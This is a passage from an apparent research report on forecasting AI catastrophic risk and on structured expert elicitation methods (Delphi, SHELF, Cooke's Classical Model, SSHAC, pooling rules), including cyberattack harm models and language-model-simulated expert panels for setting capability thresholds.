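| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

If a regulator tolerated a 5% chance of AI catastrophe this century, the risk would be acceptable by the superforecasters' estimate but not by the experts'. The two groups also disagreed about biological risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the median biorisk expert gave a 10.25% chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100. About nine in ten superforecasters gave a lower figure.

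Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument, even though participants wrote out their reasoning, debated it in teams and could earn money for persuading others. They find this puzzling if people weigh evidence methodically, but less so if people look to confirm what they already believe when the risk of an embarrassing score is remote. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the near future, where their forecasts would soon be checked.

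On some questions, discussion reduced disagreement within one group and increased it within the other. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the spread of forecasts for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38% among superforecasters and grew by 35% among experts.

Disagreement over when AGI will arrive accounts for only part of the gap on extinction. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Superforecasters raised their median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, according to Hadshar. Even with the same assumption about AGI, the experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters'. Much of the argument was over whether an advanced AI would have the means or any reason to kill everyone, which forecasts of benchmark scores cannot resolve.

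More mundane explanations are also possible. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, former participants complained of slow written exchanges and fading motivation, and one reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so another set of experts might have given quite different numbers.

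A different set of questions might also have produced different estimates. When the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. It then gave the same people examples of rare events and asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. Their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee thought that experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed, which is plausible, but the tournament did not test it. Even an effect one-thousandth as large would matter for a threshold set at a fixed probability.

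### Forecasts of AI progress since 2022

Forecasters have usually expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did. In the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

The experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed on biological risk made a similar mistake. Most did not expect AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, written with the help of 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

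The institute now surveys a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the project, which tracks forecasts by computer scientists, economists and technologists and compares them with the public's. The panel also includes superforecasters. Asking the same people repeatedly makes it easier to tell a real change of mind from a change in who answered.

AI progress nearly reached one of the panel's year-end forecasts before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, members forecast a measure by METR of the longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of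 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That rise was more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert expected by December.

Members' broader views moved much less. In summer 2025, the institute had asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Nine months later, the average rating had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

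Some of the panel's questions will never have an independent answer. To forecast AGI, for example, members estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would eventually agree that it exists. Scoring such a forecast will show how well members predicted their colleagues' opinions, which is easy to confuse with how well they predicted AGI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out a mistake in how it had presented a question of this kind.

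In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. As a member of the institute's panel, Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less, but AI reached 94% by September.

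The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, found by its AI agents, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than expected (Live Science, September 2026). Even specialist forecasters had thought this unlikely. That summer, top forecasters put the chance of it happening in 2026 at 5%, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

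Todd says two errors made his forecasts too low. He placed his early forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise. On the kind of curve that AI progress has followed, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

These misses are not independent. Benchmark scores, task lengths and revenue all rose faster than expected because AI improved faster than expected, so ten misses may reflect a single mistake. That mistake still matters because a threshold depends on the same underlying trend. But forecasters were better at predicting AI's effects than its capabilities. Most, Todd included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

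### When forecasters overestimate AI

A laboratory trial showed that forecasters had made the opposite error. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the AI group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

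Parry and colleagues had collected predictions beforehand:

| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work and did worst, although there were only 17 of them. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner to keep cells alive.

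The trial and the virology test are consistent, because a model can answer written questions as well as virologists long before it can get a novice through weeks of practical work. Forecasters expected models to take longer than they did to match virologists on the written test, but overestimated how much models would help with the practical work. It would therefore be too simple to correct their estimates by assuming that experts underestimate AI.

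### How forecasting errors affect a threshold

When a capability arrives earlier than experts expected, the threshold still works but the safeguards may not be ready. If a government requires extra safeguards once a model matches top virologists on a test, the requirement takes effect whenever that happens, whether in 2025 or 2032. But one safeguard in the study by Williams and colleagues was a legal duty for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. A government can spend years passing and enforcing such a law, and one that thought it had until 2030 would have seen little reason to hurry. The median expert thought that, if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, this duty and better protection against misuse of the models would together cut the yearly risk of a major epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%.

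Forecasting that a danger will arrive sooner than it does also causes problems. Companies pay for safeguards they do not yet need, useful products are delayed, and officials who warned of a danger that did not appear may struggle to be listened to the next time.

Misjudging how much a model helps criminals causes a different problem, because it puts the threshold in the wrong place. In the earlier fraud example, the regulator could tolerate a success rate of up to 2.5%. If analysts believe a certain test score corresponds to a 3% success rate when the true figure is 1.5%, they will restrict models that fall within the regulator's limit. The reverse mistake would let dangerous models through. A threshold based on the virologists' predictions for the laboratory trial would have been too strict for the models of mid-2025.

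The missed dates do not show that experts also underestimate the harm, because someone can be wrong about when a model will match a virologist and still be right about how many more epidemics it would cause. In the laboratory study, the most accurate forecasters put the chance of a major outbreak at 0.18%, only slightly lower than the 0.3% given by the rest. When participants learned how far off their predictions had been, 30 of the 65 who replied left their estimate of that risk unchanged.

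But late dates do distort any estimate of total risk for a particular period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If these are the only two possibilities, someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the total risk at 1.8%, and someone who gives it an 80% chance should put it at 4.2%, even though they agree about how dangerous each kind of progress would be.

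The same thing happened to the 0.3% estimate for epidemics. The experts who gave it mostly assumed that AI would not match top virologists for years. When they were asked to suppose that it had done so by early 2026, they raised the figure to 1.5%. Once o3 passed the test, their answers implied a risk closer to 1.5%. A regulator who tolerated at most 1% a year should therefore have acted at once, about five years sooner than the experts had expected.

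Even then, the regulator could not be sure that virology skill was the cause. Alexander gives the example of a forecaster who expects a weak economy if the opposition wins, only because a weak economy would make the opposition win. Similarly, if AI matches virologists by early 2026, AI is advancing quickly in general, so some of the experts' extra 1.2 percentage points may reflect other abilities that would arrive at the same time. If so, safeguards that dealt only with virology would remove less of the risk than the estimate suggests.

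## Eliciting and combining expert judgements

The way an organiser questions experts can change their answers. The simplest method is to put them in a room and ask for a number. In such meetings, the first figure mentioned tends to become an anchor that the others adjust too little, and junior members tend to defer to senior ones. The group may also settle on a figure because the meeting is about to end. Most people are also overconfident, in that they give ranges too narrow for what they know.

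Structured procedures limit these errors by controlling who sees which answers, and when. *Burning Embers*, a review by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues of how climate scientists judge levels of risk, concludes that such procedures can reduce bias and make results easier to reproduce. The procedures cannot make up for a missing record of accidents, so a panel that follows every step can still be wrong.

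### Delphi and the nominal group technique

In a Delphi study, each expert answers a questionnaire privately, without meeting the others. An organiser then sends everyone a summary of the group's answers, usually with anonymous comments, and each expert answers again. After the last round, the organiser calculates the result, typically the median for a numerical estimate and the share in favour for a statement. Anonymity limits deference to prominent experts, because nobody knows who wrote which comment, and it lets people change their minds without embarrassment.

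Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, used a Delphi study to write a checklist for reporting consensus methods in medicine. A steering committee first voted on which of 56 draft items to keep, and a panel of 72 people then rated the resulting list on a five-point scale. The organisers decided beforehand that an item would pass only if at least 80% of respondents agreed with it in at least two rounds. Between rounds, panellists saw the votes and comments. Some items reached 80% once and then fell below it, and the organisers revised these and put them to a third vote, which is a sensible guard against premature agreement. The steering committee, whose members had no vote on the panel, then settled the final list of 35 items.

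Feedback can anchor experts to the group's median. If they move towards it without learning anything new, their answers look more certain than they are. Written reasons help because experts can then respond to arguments as well as numbers.

People also drop out. Of the 72 panellists, 58 completed the first round and 51 the third. Dropout can raise the level of agreement even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a statement needs 80% support to pass, and 45 of 60 panellists (75%) support it. If five opponents leave, support rises to 82% and the statement passes.

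In the nominal group technique, members meet and silently write down their ideas before discussing them. They then take turns reading their ideas out, discuss them to clarify them, and vote on or rank them privately. The organiser adds up the votes. Writing first keeps the first speaker from influencing what others propose, and taking turns stops one person from dominating. Status still matters in the discussion, because everyone can see who proposed what. The technique is better suited to choosing which AI accidents deserve a threshold than to estimating how likely they are.

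### IDEA and SHELF

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) puts a discussion between two private rounds. Murray and colleagues adopted it for their AI risk models.

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. For quantities, experts also state how confident they are that the truth lies within their range. Asking for the extremes first makes people consider how wrong they could be before they fix on a favourite number, which limits both anchoring and overconfidence.
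2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows everyone's answers under code names. The experts compare evidence and check that they understood the question in the same way.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert answers again, in private. Nobody has to agree with anybody, so there is little pressure to settle early.
4. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines the second set of answers with a formula, often a plain average.

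The discussion is most useful for resolving disagreements that arise only because experts interpreted the question differently. Without it, a formula would average answers to different questions. For example, one expert may have put the chance of an AI-assisted attack at 5% because she counted failed attempts, while her colleagues counted only attacks that killed someone.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which the statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed, starts in much the same way. The facilitator circulates a dossier of evidence and trains the experts to express uncertainty. Each expert privately gives a plausible range, then a median, then quartiles, the points that divide the possibilities into four equally likely parts. The facilitator turns these answers into curves, displays them and asks the experts to explain the differences.

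The group then produces the final answer itself by agreeing on what an impartial observer would reasonably believe after hearing the whole discussion. The experts' own beliefs can still differ. The facilitator fits a probability curve to the group's answer and tells them what it implies, for example a one-in-ten chance of more than 40 attacks a year. The group adjusts the curve if that looks wrong.

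Unlike a formula, a group can consider the evidence behind each expert's view at this last stage. If four experts learn that the fifth has seen the results of an unpublished trial, they can move a long way towards her view, whereas a median would ignore her. But deference and premature agreement can also return during this discussion, when a confident speaker may persuade the others without new evidence, so a lot depends on the facilitator.

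### Cooke's Classical Model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model in the 1980s to give more weight to experts who are better at judging their own uncertainty. Each expert answers the questions of interest and about ten calibration questions from the same field, to which the analyst knows or will soon learn the answers. One calibration question asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016; the answer was 200. Experts may discuss the subject beforehand, but they answer individually and do not normally revise their answers after seeing other people's. A formula then combines their answers to the questions of interest into the final figure.

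For each question, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If these are well judged, the truth should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th percentile and the median 45% of the time, between the median and the 95th percentile 45% of the time, and above the 95th percentile 5% of the time. The analyst measures the mismatch between these expected shares (p) and the observed shares (s) over N questions:

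D = 2N × the sum, over the four bands, of s × ln(s / p)

D is zero for a perfect match. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with perfectly accurate percentiles would get a D at least this large through bad luck. (Analysts read it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.) Here are two invented experts who each answered ten questions:

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to median | Median to 95th | Above 95th percentile | D | Calibration score |
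|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Expert B is overconfident, because six of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have caught nine.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. This score rises as the expert's answers become more concentrated compared with a flat spread over the whole range of possible values. Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the expert's 90% ranges.

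An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, regardless of how distinguished the expert's career is. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. Suppose expert A has a calibration score of about 0.82 and an information score of 0.5, while expert B, who gives much narrower ranges, has scores of about 0.002 and 2. Their products are about 0.41 and 0.004, so A gets 99% of the weight even without a cutoff. Calibration scores often differ by factors of hundreds or thousands and information scores by much less, so B cannot make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

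Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, say that writing good calibration questions requires deep knowledge of the subject, and that finding analysts who can run the method and explain it to its funders is even harder.

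### Do performance weights work?

Cooke and his co-authors examined 530 experts in 49 studies and found that about three quarters failed the calibration test at the conventional 5% level.

Performance weights give more influence to experts who answer calibration questions well. They will naturally do well on the questions used to set them, so a fair test needs other questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, took 33 studies, set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions, and tested them on the remaining 20%. They repeated this for every possible split, and the overall score was calibration multiplied by information. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. When Cooke and colleagues extended the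 test to 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42.

Performance weighting did better than equal weighting because it gave narrower ranges, not because it was better calibrated. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Neither is bad, since a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. In the earlier 33 studies, performance weights scored about twice as high on information, which measures how narrow the ranges are. For many purposes, narrower ranges are worth a somewhat lower calibration score, but this is less clear for a risk threshold. A regulator wants to know whether the risk might exceed a limit, and a narrower range does harm if it leaves out the values above that limit.

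Critics ran their own tests of performance weights by removing one calibration question at a time, recalculating the weights from the others, and testing them on the removed question. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, found that performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, but a result at least that good would occur about one time in five if each method were equally likely to win. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) found no significant difference between the two methods across 40 studies, although their earlier analysis of 28 had favoured performance weights.

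Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weights, and Colson and Cooke repeat his example. One expert says that a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, their records are equally good, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the test removes one tail to use as the test toss, the remaining tosses favour the first expert, who gets four times the weight of the second. The combined chance of tails falls to 32%, so the forecast looks bad when checked against the removed tail. Removing a head lowers the combined chance of heads in the same way.

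The example is correct, but it also shows a weakness in the method, because a single answer can change the weights this much. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues varied which 13 questions set the weights. Seven experts had all the weight under some choices of questions and none under others. More calibration questions would help, but they are hard to find.

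Another objection is that an expert's score may reflect luck or tiredness. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create panels of imaginary experts. If the differences between real experts were only noise, real panels should score about as well as shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions, whereas chance would produce two or three such studies. So some experts are better calibrated than others, at least within one set of questions.

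Cooke had an interest in the outcome of both studies, though other researchers can check the public data. A larger limitation is that all of these tests used questions with known answers, so they don't show whether good calibration carries over to judgements about AI catastrophe.

A panel can benefit from asking experts for ranges even if it weights everyone equally. Cooke and colleagues found that predicting the true values by averaging the experts' medians gave errors 46% larger than combining their full distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result, and 65% larger than doing the same with performance weights. On the ground-beef question, the average of 48 medians was 533, while both combined distributions had medians close to the true value of 200.

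After collecting experts' ranges, an analyst must still combine them correctly. Suppose one expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities keeps most of the probability in the two original ranges, so the result still shows that the experts disagree.

### SSHAC: describing disagreement instead of removing it

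In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each asked experts about earthquake hazards at nuclear sites in the eastern United States. The two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order, according to the National Academies, but their average estimates of the hazard at particular sites differed greatly, and Livermore's were consistently higher. Two US government agencies and the institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find a better method.

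In its 1997 report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, the committee (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues) attributed such differences more to procedure than to geology. It also considered what kind of agreement a panel should seek. Experts might all accept the same value or the same probability distribution, or they might agree only that a distribution fairly represents the views of the panel or of the wider scientific community. The committee aimed for the last of these, because people who disagree about earthquakes can still agree on how divided their field is. In its trial workshops, experts differed over which single model of ground motion to use, but when they spread weights over all the models, their weights were remarkably similar.

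SSHAC studies come in four levels of cost and complexity. At the lowest level, a small team can work largely from published research. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describe a Level 3 study built around three workshops. At the first, a team of evaluators meets specialists to identify the important issues and the available data. At the second, supporters of rival models defend them under questioning. The evaluators then build a weighted set of models in working meetings. At the third workshop, they see how each choice affects the calculated hazard, and peer reviewers challenge them before they revise the models.

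Unlike in Delphi, almost everything is open to discussion, and the evaluators take responsibility for the final distribution. In a Level 4 study, a facilitator also interviews a panel of experts individually, combines their judgements, and takes responsibility for the result. At both levels, peer reviewers who have followed the work must confirm that the team considered the full range of views and justified its choices.

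The process separates advocates from evaluators, so that the person who invented a model does not also decide how much weight it gets. Questioning by colleagues limits overconfidence, because experts have to say what would make their range wrong. To guard against anchoring, the guidelines recommend presenting early hazard calculations only as ratios to a reference case, so that nobody becomes attached to an actual figure. They also recommend that evaluators not write up their preliminary models in detail, because people are reluctant to change something they have worked hard on.

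The 2018 guidelines say that the result should capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the best estimate, the shape of the spread around it and its outer limits. Evaluators should drop a model they find indefensible rather than keep it with a token weight. This keeps bad models from widening the range, but it gives evaluators a lot of power over its width. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges that no quantitative test can show that a team has got the range right, and that the study would be unnecessary if such a test existed. The peer reviewers' approval is therefore evidence that the team followed a careful process, but it isn't evidence that the range is correct.

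### Three ways to combine five answers

Most panels end with a set of different numbers and a regulator who needs one. Suppose five experts put the yearly probability of an AI-assisted epidemic at 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and the law sets a limit of 0.5%. An analyst could use any of these rules:

- **Linear pool.** Multiply each probability by the expert's weight and add the results: P = w<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>p<sub>n</sub>, where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights this is the ordinary mean.
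- **Median.** Put the answers in order and take the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if the number of experts is even.
- **Geometric mean of odds.** Turn each probability into odds, p / (1 − p). Multiply the n odds together and take the nth root to get the pooled odds, O. Then turn these back into a probability: P = O / (1 + O).

| Rule | Five experts | Over the 0.5% limit? | Without the highest expert |
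|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.23% | Yes | 0.29% |
| Median | 0.1% | No | 0.075% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.19% | No | 0.08% |

The experts' answers are the same in every row, so whether the system is legal depends on the rule used to combine them. Under the mean, it also depends on whether one expert is kept or dropped.

The mean is defensible when each expert is equally likely to be right. If there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 5%, that possibility adds one percentage point to the overall probability. The mean is also the right figure for calculating expected losses. If an epidemic would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $12.3 million a year, of which $10 million comes from the highest estimate. Giving one serious warning this much weight is often reasonable when the possible outcome is a catastrophe.

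But equal weights need a justification too. According to Budnitz and colleagues, the experts must be equally credible, rely on shared data and models to the same degree, and be an unbiased sample of their field. Otherwise one extreme answer can dominate the others and produce a result that nobody, not even the expert who gave that answer, considers representative.

Something similar happened in the Livermore study, which had five experts on ground motion. The US Department of Energy's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) shows the mean hazard at the Savannah River nuclear site with and without the fifth expert. The department also observed that median estimates of seismic hazard appeared stable. The problem persists, and OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, based on the 2023 US earthquake model, come with a caution that outliers can dominate an average.

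The median is defensible when extreme answers are likely to be mistakes or exaggerations, or when the regulator wants to know what the middle of the field believes. Here it exceeds the limit only if at least three of the five experts' estimates do. However, it ignores how far above the limit the other estimates are, which is a serious defect in a rule meant to prevent disasters. If the two most worried experts had said 50% and 90%, the median would still be 0.1%.

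The geometric mean of odds suits cases where experts' estimates differ by multiples, as they often do for rare events, because it treats the step from 0.01% to 0.1% as about the same size as the step from 0.1% to 1%. It also gives the same result whether the analyst pools the odds before or after accounting for new evidence. For example, if a laboratory result doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds double too. Colson and Cooke mention this property, which statisticians call being "externally Bayesian", as one of the arguments for geometric pooling.

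The drawback is that a very low answer affects the result as much as a very high one. If the least worried expert said 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the pooled figure would fall from 0.19% to 0.08%, while the mean would hardly change. An answer of zero would make the pooled probability zero, whatever the other experts said. If the other four answers stayed the same, the most worried expert would have to say about 86% for the result to exceed the limit. The rule is hard to defend if some experts give tiny probabilities without considering how small they should be.

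The SSHAC committee also considered when to give an unusual expert less weight. It defined an outlier as someone whose view is far from the rest of the panel's and who cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. A well-argued high estimate is therefore not an outlier. The committee's example was an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity could occur throughout the north-western United States. If only one specialist in a hundred would take that view seriously, a panel that represents the field should give it a weight of 1/100, not 1/5.

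If the analyst gives the 5% estimate a weight of 1/100 and divides the rest equally among the other four experts, the mean falls to 0.34%, below the limit. The mean rises above the limit once the weight of the high estimate exceeds about 4.5%. The verdict therefore depends on whether more than about one specialist in 22 shares the high estimate. A panel of five is too small to show this, but a survey of the field could help.

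The organisers should choose the rule for combining answers before anyone sees them, because afterwards people can favour whichever rule gives the verdict they want. A company that wants to release its model could argue for the median and a campaigner who wants to stop it could argue for the mean, both with respectable reasons. The organisers should also settle in advance how they will decide whether to remove a panel member, and Budnitz and colleagues strongly recommend agreeing formal criteria for this with the panel. They should also decide how to treat an answer of zero and what to do if someone has plainly misread the question.

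Announcing the rule lets experts game it. If the rule uses the mean, the most worried expert can push the result over the limit alone by giving any figure above 1.34%, and someone who privately believes 1% might be tempted to do so. Exaggeration affects the median much less, since an expert already above it cannot move it by going higher. Organisers can discourage exaggeration by requiring written reasons and publishing all five answers beside the pooled figure, with names removed if necessary.

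## Expert elicitation applied to AI risk

Several research teams have asked experts to estimate AI risk numerically, or have built models that need such estimates. To set a threshold, a regulator would need estimates that link a level of capability to an amount of harm. Existing studies either base that link on limited evidence or estimate the risk from AI as a whole, which is of little use for assessing any one system.

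### From a test score to a dollar figure

Murray and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, designed a method that makes the link explicit and tried it on nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, they multiply four factors: the number of groups that carry out such attacks, the number of attempts each group makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

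One of the nine is ransomware, software that locks a company's files until it pays. Here is how the method handles the number of groups that use ransomware against small and medium-sized companies:

1. The researchers estimate the harm without AI. They assumed that 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs about $0.8 million. That comes to about $102 million a year.
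2. They choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, to represent AI capability. For the number of groups they used BountyBench, which tests whether an AI system can find real flaws in software. They expected skill at the early stages of an attack to affect how many groups try one.
3. They rank the tasks by difficulty and put a question to experts about several of them. If this were the hardest task an AI system could reliably solve, how many groups would there be?
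4. They work out how far up the ranking today's best AI has reached.
5. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, this gives a spread of possible yearly harm.

The values Murray and colleagues published for the number of groups come from simulated experts, which are language models playing cybersecurity specialists. In the harm figures below, only the number of groups changes, and the other three factors stay at their values without AI.

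| AI available to attackers | Groups: most likely number | Groups: 5th to 95th percentile | Yearly harm: most likely | Yearly harm: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | | $102 million | |
| Best AI of late 2025 | 12 | 4 to 58 | $123 million | $38 million to $592 million |
| AI that solves the hardest tasks | 18 | 5 to 64 | $181 million | $52 million to $655 million |

Suppose a regulator would tolerate $150 million a year in harm from attacks of this kind. On the most likely values, the best AI of late 2025 is under the limit and an AI system that solves the hardest tasks is over it, so the capability threshold belongs somewhere in between. But the estimates are too uncertain to locate it more precisely, because both ranges run from far below $150 million to about four times that figure, even with three of the four factors held fixed.

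In step 4, the experts' imaginary AI system, which solves everything up to a certain difficulty and usually fails beyond it, did not match the best real agent for which the team had results. That agent, a version of OpenAI's Codex, had solved five of the 47 ranked tasks (numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41). The team added up these ranks to get 113, then added ranks from the easiest task upwards until one more would have passed 113 (1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105). It therefore treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14, although the agent had solved only two of them, with up to three attempts at each. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect.

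The figures without AI are more reliable, because a specialist can compare them with experience. Murray and colleagues tested this by replacing three of twelve probabilities in a model, and the reasons for them, with false ones before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The test used only one reviewer, and nobody could run it on the estimates for future AI, because there is no experience to compare them with.

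### What nine experts disagreed about

For the human panel, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after an online discussion led by superforecasters. The process can take up to a month of part-time work per scenario, and the panel covered only the ransomware scenario.

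The experts disagreed about criminals as much as about AI, and a better benchmark would not settle the disagreement about criminals. Some doubted that better AI would bring in many new groups, because technical skill is not the main barrier. The ransomware operation LockBit, for example, asked its partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and a gang needs a known name before victims take its threats seriously. Others expected newcomers to work alone, using old ransomware code that anyone can find.

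Estimates of counts and costs varied much more than estimates of probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. They also spread further apart as the test tasks got harder. The human panel's results for total harm were so skewed that the mean lay above the 75th percentile. A regulator who compares expected harm with a tolerance would therefore rely heavily on the highest estimates, on which the experts agreed least.

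Individual mistakes also matter with only nine experts, because each supplies a ninth of the simulated results and averaging would not remove the errors. One expert gave a figure for a world with AI that was a third of the figure without it, and seems to have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. This is hard to interpret because an expert who gives a narrow range far from the group may be overconfident and unaware of the disagreement, or may have good reason to be confident because they know something the others don't.

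Even a perfect estimate for this scenario would cover only a small part of cybercrime. To set a threshold, Murray and colleagues propose that a regulator work out how each scenario relates to the wider category it represents and scale the overall limit down to match. If the regulator tolerated $3 billion of added harm from cybercrime, and ransomware attacks of this kind made up 2% of cybercrime, the limit for those attacks would be $60 million. At 4%, it would be $120 million. Someone would also have to estimate that percentage, and AI may change which crimes are profitable. The models also leave out any improvement in companies' defences and assume that attackers can get round an AI developer's safeguards.

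### Language models in place of experts

Because human panels are slow, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented identities, such as a specialist who tests companies' security by attacking it, and asked each for estimates and reasons. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

Panels of human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of counts and costs were up to 70% lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated panel's. A regulator's decision to ban or approve a model could therefore depend on which panel it used.

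In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the simulated estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 made attacks less harmful. Part of the reason was a real judgement, that clumsy AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. The rest came from the arithmetic. For counts and costs, the team used curves whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

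Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow and symmetrical, which can lower the expected harm even when the most likely value stays the same. Suppose the estimate without AI has a most likely value of 10 and a range of 1 to 100, which gives a mean of 23.5. If a simulated expert also considers 10 most likely but gives a range of 5 to 15, the mean falls to 10 and the expected harm more than halves.

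Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels more thoroughly. Nobody can observe the true success rate of an attack that has not happened, so they started with AI agents' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks, which can be measured. They hid one score at a time, showed a panel of five simulated experts the remaining scores, and asked for an estimate of the missing one. With two leading commercial models playing the experts, the correlation between estimates and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the other agents' average score.

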